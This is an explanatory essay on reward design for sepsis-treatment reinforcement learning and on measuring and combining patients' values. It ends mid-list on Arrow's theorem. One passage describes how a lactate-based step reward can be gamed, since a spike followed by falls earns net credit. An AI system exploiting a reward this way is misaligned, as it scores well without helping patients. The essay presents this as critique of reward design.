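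Scaling the rewards up or down does not change how the two treatments rank. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses +1 and −1, which would give the same order as ±100. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, still treat ±100 as a standard reward to compare new ones against.

To account for disability, the reward should give a disabled survivor 200*u* − 100 points. If *u* is 0.5, a disabled survivor earns zero points, the intensive treatment scores −7 and the gentler one scores 4.4, so the recommendation changes. The formula is simple, but the developer also needs records of which survivors were disabled and has to decide whose *u* to use.

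The reward also ignores what treatment is like for the patient. A patient who spends two days on a ventilator and one who spends three weeks on it earn the same score if both survive. Some developers have included the length of treatment in the reward. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review of 21 studies, describe a system for taking patients off ventilators that loses points for every extra hour on the machine, and somebody had to decide how many points to deduct.

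Patients' own limits on treatment are missing for a different reason. Komorowski and colleagues left out patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival and their decisions would have distorted the software's training. This was sensible given the reward, but it also removed many of the cases in which a family or a doctor had decided that something mattered more than survival, so the software had little chance to learn from them.

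Designers also have to choose when to count survivors. Komorowski and colleagues chose 90 days because long-term survival matters to patients. Xu and colleagues count deaths only up to discharge from intensive care, so a patient who dies two weeks after leaving the unit still counts as a success. They argue that a system should be judged only on what it can control.

### Judging a policy from past records

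The researchers could not safely try the policy on patients, so they estimated its value from patients whom doctors had already treated. Their method, importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors chose the treatments the software would have chosen. To calculate a patient's weight, the analyst divides the probability that the new policy would give the recorded dose at each step by the probability that clinicians would give it, then multiplies the results.

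Suppose clinicians gave the software's recommended dose half the time at one step and a fifth of the time at the next. A patient who received it at both steps has a weight of (1/0.5) × (1/0.2) = 10. A patient who received a different dose at either step has a weight of zero. If clinicians gave the recommended dose half the time, independently at each step, only one patient in 8,192 would receive it at all 13 steps.

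Several of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). In its test set of 3,855 patients with sepsis, a learned policy matched the treatment of only 25 on average, and those patients had unusually short stays. The estimate of the policy's performance therefore rests on few patients. It also depends on knowing how likely clinicians were to give each dose, and *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that errors in those probabilities can make the estimate highly inaccurate.

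Komorowski and colleagues reduced the problem by evaluating a version of their policy that gave the recommended dose 99% of the time and another dose 1% of the time. No patient then has a weight of exactly zero, but a single mismatch still makes the weight very small. In the second set of hospitals, they estimated the policy's value at 84.5 and the clinicians' at 56.9.

On a scale from −100 to 100, a value of 84.5 means about 8% of patients die. The recorded hospital mortality was 16.4%, so the policy would have roughly halved it. Komorowski and colleagues note that every attempt over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop a new treatment that reduces sepsis deaths had failed. It would be surprising if adjusting the doses of two old treatments halved mortality.

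*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019), the main published criticism, points out that by the AI Clinician team's own estimates, giving no drugs usually scored better than the clinicians' treatment. The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the no-drug estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI policy's score, because the policy recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

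The reply explains the odd result, and Gottesman and colleagues saw the same effect in their data. But it concedes that a policy can score well because of which patients the method keeps. Not all the patients whose treatment matched the AI policy had gone untreated, but this group could still have been unusual in other ways.

As a second kind of evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues plotted the same relationship for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and the curves looked much the same. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small, so patients on low doses seemed both to match the policy and to do well.

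Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the system. For one patient they plotted, their version recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure was dangerously low. The developers objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, a much smaller group of patients and a single hand-picked case. That objection to the example is fair, but Gottesman and colleagues had independently found that learned policies tended to undertreat the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so aggressive treatment looked worse than lighter treatment, which had almost never been tried on them.

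The AI Clinician's ban on rare treatments partly guards against this. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237, the recommendation is based on 5% of patients or fewer.

The policy also depends on how the developer groups patients. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted their patients into 100 groups twice, from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed on only about 26% of treatments. Jeter and colleagues objected that four-hour steps hide rapid changes. Blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step, and the data may then show a vasopressor given to a patient with normal pressure. The developers accepted that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise with the available data.

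Other facts never reach the record. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* points out that some fluid loss is not recorded electronically, so software could advise more fluid for a patient who is already visibly swollen. Komorowski and colleagues described their system as a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready for clinical use, and these problems support that description.

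### Rewarding improvement along the way

Jeter and colleagues also criticised the reward. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors to correct blood pressure within minutes or hours, and a reward based only on survival at 90 days gives the software no direct feedback on whether they did. Many developers therefore add smaller rewards at each step. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its sepsis reward on the SOFA score, which rates failure across six organ systems from 0 to 24, and argues that this suits a series of treatment decisions better than the final outcome alone.

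*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives a full formula. Survival earns 15 points, death costs 15, and a breach of sepsis guidelines costs 10. The patient's condition adds or subtracts points at each step:

Step reward = −0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

Lactate often builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The tanh function flattens out, so no change in lactate can raise or lower the reward by more than 2 points. The reward also falls by 0.025 if the SOFA score is above zero and stays the same.

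With these coefficients, and with lactate measured in the usual unit, millimoles per litre, a fall of 1 in lactate adds 1.52 to the reward. SOFA would have to fall by about 12, half its range, to add as much.

The formula can also reward changes that do the patient no good. Suppose lactate jumps by 5 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next five. The formula subtracts 2 points for the jump and adds 7.6 for the falls, for a net gain of 5.6, although lactate is back where it started. The developers cap the total reward, which limits such gains, and no doctor could produce this exact pattern on purpose. But software that searches thousands of records for the highest score may still find subtler versions.

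One mathematical remedy is to give each state a health score, *Φ*, and set the step reward at *γΦ*(next state) − *Φ*(present state). Over a whole stay, the intermediate terms cancel out. If *Φ* is zero at the end, the discounted sum depends only on the patient's starting state, so no choice of treatment can inflate it. These step rewards help the software learn from outcomes that arrive late. But as Xu and colleagues point out, they leave the best policy unchanged, so if the original reward counted only deaths, the new one in effect does too. Xu and colleagues therefore keep the form of the health score but also penalize more intensive treatment, which brings back the question of how large the penalty should be.

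In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, the AI Clinician's developers defended leaving physiological targets out of the reward. They cited trials in which trying to improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels could worsen survival, and said that experienced doctors often warn juniors against treating the numbers rather than the patient.

*Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review, found that starting vasopressors early brought patients to their target blood pressure sooner and cleared lactate faster. However, two adequately powered randomised trials found no improvement in survival or recovery. A reward based on lactate would have counted the early treatment as a success. The tr
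ial results also cast some doubt on the AI Clinician's preference for wider use of vasopressors, although the trials tested one rule for all patients rather than doses chosen for each patient state.

### Penalising dangerous doses

Another repair is to subtract points for doses that experts consider unsafe. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with clinical experts to define four situations in which a dose would be unsafe, then retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe dose. Blood pressure in the table is mean arterial pressure in mm Hg.

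| Patient's condition | Penalised dose | How often clinicians gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| Pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Pressure of 55 or less, with signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Pressure of 75 or more, with signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid | 37.4% |

Clinicians had made one of the choices that the experts called unsafe at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079 points and the retrained one at 18,929. The retrained model's total is 12% lower than the clinicians', so most of these choices remained.

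Festor and colleagues found by trial and error that a 30-point penalty was needed to change the policy. Survival and death are 200 points apart, so one penalised dose lowers the expected reward as much as a 15-percentage-point fall in the chance of survival. Nobody measured whether the doses do that much harm. The team also did not compare patients' outcomes after safe and unsafe doses, because it is difficult to judge a policy from past records.

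Clinicians also left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. Some of this was probably error. But Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and they acknowledge that some dying patients remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. A dying patient or her family may have wanted no more drugs, but the penalty for withholding them is the same as for an oversight.

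### Keeping objectives separate

A developer can postpone combining the goals into one number. Xu and colleagues had a language model write candidate reward functions and scored each on three aims: how well it tracked survival and stable organ function, whether it avoided giving credit for decisions based on old measurements, and whether it favoured less intensive treatment. They kept the candidates on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no other candidate scored better on one aim without scoring worse on another.

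Somebody still has to choose a candidate from the frontier. Xu and colleagues chose the one closest to the "utopia point", an imaginary option with the best available score on every aim. Which candidate is closest can depend on the units used for the scores, so this method is less neutral than it sounds.

The two sepsis treatments are both on the frontier, because the intensive one has better survival (62% against 58%) and the gentler one leaves more people in full health (46.4% against 31%). The utopia point would be 62% survival with 46.4% in full health. The gentler treatment is closer to it, falling short by 4 percentage points on survival, while the intensive one falls short by 15.4 on full health. But if the analyst first rescales each aim so that the worse option scores 0 and the better one scores 1, the two are equally close, so the choice of scale is in effect a value judgement about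 how much each aim matters.

A doctor at the bedside could show a patient both options and ask which they prefer. Xu and colleagues' method fixes the choice before training, and the patient receives advice based on the chosen reward.

### Inferring values from what clinicians do

Developers can also use inverse reinforcement learning to avoid setting the weights themselves. They start with the doses that clinicians gave and look for a reward that would make those doses the best choice. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* that the classical method assumes clinicians choose almost optimally, which is often untrue when expertise and hospital protocols vary.

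The problem would remain even if clinicians were perfect, because a dose depends both on what the doctor expects to happen and on how much she values each outcome, and the record contains only the dose. Two doctors could choose the gentler sepsis treatment for different reasons and leave identical charts. One accepts the survival figures of 62% and 58% and sets *u* at 0.5. The other cares only about survival, but thinks that a weak heart reduces the patient's chance of survival under the intensive treatment to 55%.

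Software that assumes both doctors believe the 62% figure will conclude that both are trying to avoid disability. It will then advise the gentler treatment for later patients with strong hearts, for whom the second doctor would have chosen the intensive one. Thousands more charts of the same kind would not help, because each fits both explanations. A reward of zero for every outcome would fit them too, since it makes all treatments equally good.

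To separate doctors' values from their beliefs, a researcher needs other information, such as the doctors' own survival estimates at the time, or has to assume what they believed. The untreated low blood pressure in Festor and colleagues' data is an example of this problem. The same missing dose could mean that a doctor expected the patient to recover anyway, had decided not to prolong the patient's death, or had not noticed the low blood pressure.

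### Learning from comparisons

It may be easier to say which of two patients did better than to give either a score. Tan and colleagues used this idea on 25,370 intensive-care stays. A language model read each patient's discharge summary and rated the course of the illness from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired patients with different ratings. They then trained a reward model to give the better course in each pair a higher total, *R*, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

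Probability that course *i* is better than course *j* = exp(*Rᵢ*) / (exp(*Rᵢ*) + exp(*Rⱼ*))

A lead of one point means a 73% probability of being better. Because the method learns from comparisons of how patients fared, it does not have to assume that their doctors chose well. Its policies were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock than policies trained on outcomes such as survival, while mortality was similar. These estimates also come from past records.

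Unlike the AI Clinician's reward, this one distinguishes between good and poor survival, but the distinctions come from the rating scale. Scores of 1 and 2 are for patients who died, 3 is for survival with severe unresolved complications, 4 for partial recovery, and 5 for a good recovery. Any survival therefore ranks above any death, even for a patient who had said she would rather die than live with such complications.

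The scale also ranks a long, largely irreversible decline that ends in death above a rapid and possibly preventable one. That makes sense as a judgement about care, because doctors might have saved the second patient. A patient who dreads a slow death on machines might rank them in the opposite order. Three clinicians checked the language model's ratings for a sample of 150 summaries. Their agreement would show that the model applied the scale as doctors do, but not that patients would accept the scale.

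### Tests on patients

Systems trained with better rewards still need trials. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, concludes that most evidence on using AI to guide fluids is still retrospective and suitable only for generating hypotheses. Experiments that show doctors the AI Clinician's suggestions, such as *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measure what doctors prescribe rather than whether patients do better.

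The evidence is stronger for sepsis alerts. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of one alert, TREWS, across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The two groups may have differed in other ways. An alert also leaves the choice of dose to the doctor.

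Vasopressin is the closest comparison for dosing. Doctors often add this drug when the first vasopressor is not enough, and a reinforcement-learning study called OVISS used past records to learn when to start it. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, urges caution because the study's estimated reduction in deaths was larger than earlier evidence suggests. In randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04, so the drugs may have had no effect on mortality.

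*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that compares starting vasopressin early with starting it late. The late group starts vasopressin only when the other vasopressors reach four times the dose that triggers it in the early group. The trial will provide direct evidence about the same decision as the rule that OVISS learned, but it does not test that rule. Its primary outcome is death from any cause within 28 days, which does not distinguish between survivors, and neither does the AI Clinician's reward.

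## Measuring what patients and clinicians value

Researchers can count deaths in a trial, or train software on a reward of plus or minus 100, without asking patients how they feel about disability. But to score a disabled survivor at 200*u* − 100 points, they need somebody to supply *u*. For the two sepsis treatments, they only have to measure whether a patient's *u* is above or below the switch point of 0.79, though even that can be difficult when her *u* is close to it.

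### Four ways to ask

Yu and colleagues describe several methods. The simplest is the rating scale, in which the researcher describes life with the disability and asks the person to place it on a line from 0 (death) to 100 (full health). A mark at 65 gives a *u* of 0.65. This takes a minute, but it assumes that a step from 20 to 30 means as much to her as a step from 80 to 90. She also gives up nothing by choosing one number over another, and the question involves no risk, unlike the sepsis decision.

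In a time trade-off, the person compares a fixed period with the disability to a shorter period in full health. The researcher varies the length of the healthy period until the person has no preference between the two. If ten years with the disability are worth *x* healthy years to her, then *u*, the utility she assigns to living with the disability, is *x*/10. The calculation assumes that she values every year equally. Someone who cares most about the next few years will give up distant ones more readily, which makes the disability look worse than she thinks it is.

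In the standard gamble, the person chooses between living with the disability for certain and taking a gamble with a probability *p* of full health and 1 − *p* of death. The researcher varies *p* until she has no preference. At that point, *u* equals the gamble's expected utility, which is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. This assumes that she weights each outcome in proportion to its probability. If she dreads any chance of dying, she will refuse the gamble until *p* is very high, so *u* will be high even if she thinks the disability is awful.

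In a discrete choice experiment, the person makes a series of choices between options that differ in several ways at once, and a statistical model estimates how much weight she gives to each feature. Suppose the options are treatments with different chances of full recovery (*F*) and of survival with disability (*D*), in percentage points. One common model is:

log(odds of choosing A over B) = *β*<sub>F</sub> × (*F*<sub>A</sub> − *F*<sub>B</sub>) + *β*<sub>D</sub> × (*D*<sub>A</sub> − *D*<sub>B</sub>)

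Death has a weight of zero, so *u* is *β*<sub>D</sub>/*β*<sub>F</sub>. If her choices give weights of 0.10 for recovery and 0.07 for survival with disability, *u* is 0.7. The gentler sepsis treatment raises the chance of full recovery by 15.4 points and lowers the chance of survival with disability by 19.4 points, so the log odds of choosing it are 0.10 × 15.4 − 0.07 × 19.4, or about 0.18, which is a probability of 55%. The gentler treatment scores higher with her *u*, but according to the model she would still pick the intensive one 45% of the time.

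The model assumes that people add up the values they place on a treatment's features. It fits badly if someone has a firm rule, such as refusing any treatment with more than a 25% chance of severe disability.

### Measuring one patient twice

Suppose a researcher asks the same patient two of these questions. In the time trade-off, the patient would give up three of ten years to be healthy. In the standard gamble, she has no preference between disability for certain and an 80% chance of full health.

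| Method | *u* | Intensive | Gentler | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | 0.7 | 0.527 | 0.545 | Gentler |
| Standard gamble | 0.8 | 0.558 | 0.557 | Intensive |

The choice of method has changed the treatment, although the patient and the medical facts are the same. She could have answered both questions honestly. If she values each year 5% less than the one before, her time trade-off answer implies a *u* of about 0.75, which accounts for half the gap between the two results. A reluctance to gamble with her life could explain the rest.

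The standard gamble seems the better guide because, like the sepsis decision, it involves a risk of death. But to accept the gamble she has to give up certain survival, which neither sepsis treatment offers. If her answer of 80% partly reflects a reluctance to give up that certainty, it overstates her *u* for this decision.

The table also shows that the two possible mistakes differ in size. Choosing the gentler treatment lowers her expected utility by only about 0.001 if her true *u* is 0.8, whereas choosing the intensive one lowers it by 0.018 if her true *u* is 0.7. A doctor who thinks the two answers equally likely to be right should therefore lean towards the gentler treatment. Software that reports only the top-ranked option would switch from one treatment to the other without showing how close their expected utilities were.

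### Why the answers change

Yu and colleagues warn that the framing of these questions can also change the answers, as it can with a risk shown on a doctor's screen. If the patient insisted on a 90% chance of full health when the researcher spoke of a 20% chance of death instead of an 80% chance of full health, her measured *u* would rise to 0.9 even though her disability had not changed.

The timing of the question also matters. A healthy person imagining a disability may think mostly of what she would lose, while someone who has lived with it for a year knows what she can still do and may rate it higher. Surveys of the public and of disabled survivors can therefore produce different values for the same condition. *Patient priorities and ICU care in adults receiving mechanical ventilation* notes that priorities may also change during a critical illness, and that hospital records often omit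 them. A patient making a decision has not yet adapted to the disability that may result, though she may adapt later. It seems reasonable to tell her how survivors rate their own lives and then let her answer for herself.

The most detailed figures on people changing their answers come from studies of who should receive a kidney, which researchers run partly to inform allocation rules. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make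 them harder to recognise.

The researchers analysed the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers. On the three easy pairs, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs, they went against it 12% to 14% of the time. Only five people always gave the same answer to each of the six pairs.

Carelessness does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. The survey asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Answers that went against a person's usual choice also took longer. For one pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual answers. People changed their minds most when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the discrete choice formula predicts.

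Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs. Models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. By this measure, people were only slightly more consistent with themselves across sessions than with each other. Some of the disagreement comes from the modelling, because the figure was only 88.6% even for simulated participants who followed a fixed rule.

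Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and their answers to harder pairs were again less stable. Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Others kept changing the weights they gave to features. One type of AI model made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people who were stable on both.

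A developer would want to follow a considered change of mind but ignore an answer given out of tiredness. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not distinguish the two, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. Some people may have no preference between two patients, so *Indecision Modeling (2020)*, another kidney-allocation study, examined indecision instead of assuming that everyone has a strict preference.

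These participants were lay people choosing for invented strangers, and the sessions were only days apart. Patients choosing for themselves might think harder, or be too frightened to think clearly. Dropout may also have affected the 2025 results, since only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks finished three sessions. Still, a single answer near 0.79 is weak evidence about which sepsis treatment a patient would choose next week.

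### When the patient cannot speak

When an intensive-care patient is too ill to answer these questions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. In many countries the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen if she could, an approach that *Paediatric Preference Prediction* and other works on medical ethics call substituted judgement.

Researchers test surrogates by presenting hypothetical scenarios to patients who can still answer and asking their relatives to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Those chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint, and discussing treatment preferences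 beforehand did not improve accuracy. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71%. The evidence on prior discussion is mixed, though, as the later review includes a 1994 study in which discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy.

Even these percentages can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of stroke scenarios, found 76.5% agreement overall. In one scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for every patient would have been slightly more accurate. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It ranged from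 −0.02 to 0.18 across the four scenarios.

Shalowitz and colleagues showed that it may take little personal knowledge of a patient to predict their wishes as accurately as a surrogate does. They used surveys of the American public to write a rule, which predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will not want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than average. The rule also would not help to choose between the two sepsis treatments if disabled survivors can still think and communicate, because it would predict that nearly everyone wants life-saving treatment, and both treatments can save lives.

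Some apparent errors by surrogates may be deliberate. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly educated White women in the United States, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A daughter who knows that her mother would refuse a ventilator may still ask for one. Doctors do not always bring the conversation back to the patient's values. Smith's *Many ICU talks with family fall short on shared decision-making* describes a recent study of family meetings in intensive care. In most of them, participants did not consider what mattered most to the patient when they discussed a specific decision.

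*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites a study in which a third of surrogates who made decisions for relatives in intensive care developed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress disorder.

### Predicting a patient's preferences

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate what an incapacitated patient wants from a large survey of other people. The proposal is based on evidence, described in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, that treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion.

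*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction (2025)* presents the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. It uses survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used data that a hospital would probably hold, and a third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted participants' choices better than their partners did, with up to 70.6% accuracy. As with the accuracy of surrogates, this figure means little unless we know how often guessing "yes" for everyone would be right.

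Choosing the prediction target is as hard here as it was in the care-management programme. In a BMJ blog post, developers planning a resuscitation tool ask whether it should predict the instruction on the patient's record, the one she would have wanted, or the one she and her doctor would have agreed on after talking. Recorded instructions are the easiest to obtain, but some may contain a doctor's assumption that nobody checked with the patient.

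Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose the P4, a language model fine-tuned on a patient's own emails, health records, social media posts or answers to questions about treatment. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The P4 might find signs that S would want it to continue even if most women like her would not. It would also predict how much say she would give her family and how sure she is of her preferences.

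Critics of the original predictor argued that a patient's treatment should follow from her own reasons, and that what people of her age and religion want is the wrong kind of evidence. Using the patient's own words, as the P4 does, meets part of this objection. Some critics reply that a language model still cannot appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues think this demands more of software than of relatives. If a husband correctly reports what his wife said she wanted, nobody complains that he does not understand why. This is a good answer when the P4 finds a clear statement in an old email, but it is less convincing when the system infers a preference she never expressed, because the system is then guessing at her decision rather than reporting it as the husband does.

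Other objections concern the data. People may not want a hospital to read their emails, and they often post a flattering version of their lives online. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues reply that people should choose in advance which sources the system may use, and that a hospital could run the model on its own computers. They add that people also present polished versions of themselves when they fill in forms about their future care.

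The model may also default to the views most common in its original training data. This would do the most harm to patients with unusual values, the people a personalised system should help most. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that developers can test for and fix. They may be right, but a test would have to report accuracy separately for patients with unusual values.

Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction of their wishes is correct, so Earp and colleagues propose testing the P4 on people who can still answer hypothetical questions and, where possible, on people shortly before they lose capacity. The kidney studies suggest a limit on its accuracy. On the hard pairs, people made their usual choice about 87% of the time, so even a program that knew everyone's usual choice would be wrong about 13% of the time.

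Several critics say that the P4 would have to be much more accurate than relatives to justify its cost and privacy risks. Earp and colleagues accept that the case for it would be strongest if it were, but argue that a P4 only as accurate as relatives could still help patients who have no relatives, and could relieve other patients' relatives of some of the burden. As of April 2026, they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote both P4 papers and both of the kidney studies that repeated questions across sessions, discloses in the 2025 kidney study that he founded and owns Patient Preference Predictors, Inc.

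In the interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a tool that predicts patients' treatment preferences. The other five said they would not use it because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Surrogates wanted to decide how doctors used the prediction, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care.

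*Patient preference predictors revisited*, a 2025 paper, reports that clinicians had not adopted any predictor 18 years after the first proposal. The paper attributes this to a design that copies advance directives (documents in which people record their wishes for future care) and so reduces a person to a few general preferences for every setting. The sepsis example supports this criticism, because the doctor needs to know specifically how much risk of death the patient would accept to avoid disability.

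### Past choices and clinicians' estimates

Past choices have an advantage over questionnaire answers because the person had to live with the consequences. But, like the doses in the sepsis records, they reveal values only to someone who knows the circumstances. A man who twice left hospital early may hate being a patient, or he may have had nobody to look after his children.

A patient answering a hypothetical question, by contrast, can explain exactly what she means, but she may say what sounds admirable or be wrong about what she would do. When her past choices conflict with her stated values, a doctor who can still talk to her should ask about the conflict, because she might regret the earlier choice.

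Experienced clinicians may also misjudge a patient's values. Shalowitz and colleagues cite several studies in which physicians predicted patients' wishes even less accurately than relatives did. Better training might improve those predictions, but a doctor who is right about patients on average can still give many of them the wrong treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a unit's sepsis patients have a *u* of 0.6 and half have a *u* of 0.95. A doctor who uses the exact average for every patient will put *u* at 0.775, just below the switch point, and choose the gentler treatment for everyone, although half of them would have been better off with the intensive one.

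Even a crude method of asking each patient would separate the two groups, because both are far from 0.79. For a patient close to 0.79, the doctor could ask in two ways and, if the answers point to different treatments, describe both and let the patient choose. A patient with sepsis may not have time for this, so it is often best to ask before sedation or, for people at high risk, before they fall ill.

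A patient can also say who should decide for her if she becomes unable to, a preference that a doctor's estimate of *u* leaves out. In a survey that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often do not know what the patient wants. A doctor would have to ask each patient to find out whether she is one of them.

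## Combining the values of patients, clinicians and institutions

A measured value of *u* belongs to one person, but a hospital that sets a default recommendation has to consider many patients. A doctor may also face a patient, a family and a manager who want different things. Combining several people's preferences into one ranking, weight or rule is called aggregation. The simplest method is to take an average.

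### Averages and majorities

Suppose half of a unit's sepsis patients have a *u* of 0.95 and half have a *u* of 0.5. The mean is 0.725, which is below the switch point of 0.79. Software that uses the mean therefore recommends the gentler treatment to everyone, as did the doctor who relied on her patients' average. The table shows how much expected utility each group loses as a result.

| Policy | Patients with *u* = 0.95 | Patients with *u* = 0.5 | Average |
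|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler treatment for all | 0.574 | 0.522 | 0.548 |
| Intensive treatment for all | 0.605 | 0.465 | 0.535 |
| Each patient's better treatment | 0.605 | 0.522 | 0.563 |

Under the gentler policy, each patient in the first group loses about 0.03, which is as bad for her as swapping a 3% chance of full health for a 3% chance of death. Using the mean to pick the policy with the higher total would be correct if the unit had to treat everyone alike, but the unit can treat patients differently.

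A majority vote and the mean can favour different treatments. If 60% of the patients have a *u* of 0.95, most would vote for the intensive treatment, but the mean is 0.77, which still favours the gentler one. A vote doesn't account for how much each patient stands to lose, which is 0.057 for a patient in the minority and 0.030 for one in the majority. Using the mean takes these amounts into account, but assumes that 0.01 on one patient's scale matters as much as 0.01 on another's.

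### A vote with no winner

Votes can also fail to produce a winner when there are more than two options. Yu and colleagues describe the nominal group technique, in which people write down their preferences separately, discuss them and then vote. This reduces the pressure to agree with the group, but the final vote can still be inconclusive.

Suppose a patient with sepsis is getting worse and there are three options. Comfort care (C) relieves pain and distress without trying to prolong life. A time-limited trial (T) is intensive treatment for a few days, then a decision on whether to continue. Full treatment (F) is intensive treatment with no planned end.

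| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | C | T | F |
| Clinician | T | F | C |
| Family | F | C | T |

The patient dreads machines. The clinician thinks a trial of a few days will show whether treatment is working. The family want everything done, but they would rather she were spared the trial if the doctors are going to stop treatment anyway.

The patient and the family prefer C to T, so C beats T by two votes to one. T beats F with the votes of the patient and the clinician, and F beats C with the votes of the clinician and the family. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three people prefer another option. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

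If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result. The group ends up with full treatment if it first votes between comfort care and the trial, comfort care if it first votes between the trial and full treatment, and the trial if it first votes between full treatment and comfort care. Software that compared the options in a fixed order would always return an answer, and nobody would see that the order had decided it.

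### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method of combining rankings would do better. He set out five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their modern form:

- The method works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
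- No one person's preferences always determine the group ranking.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

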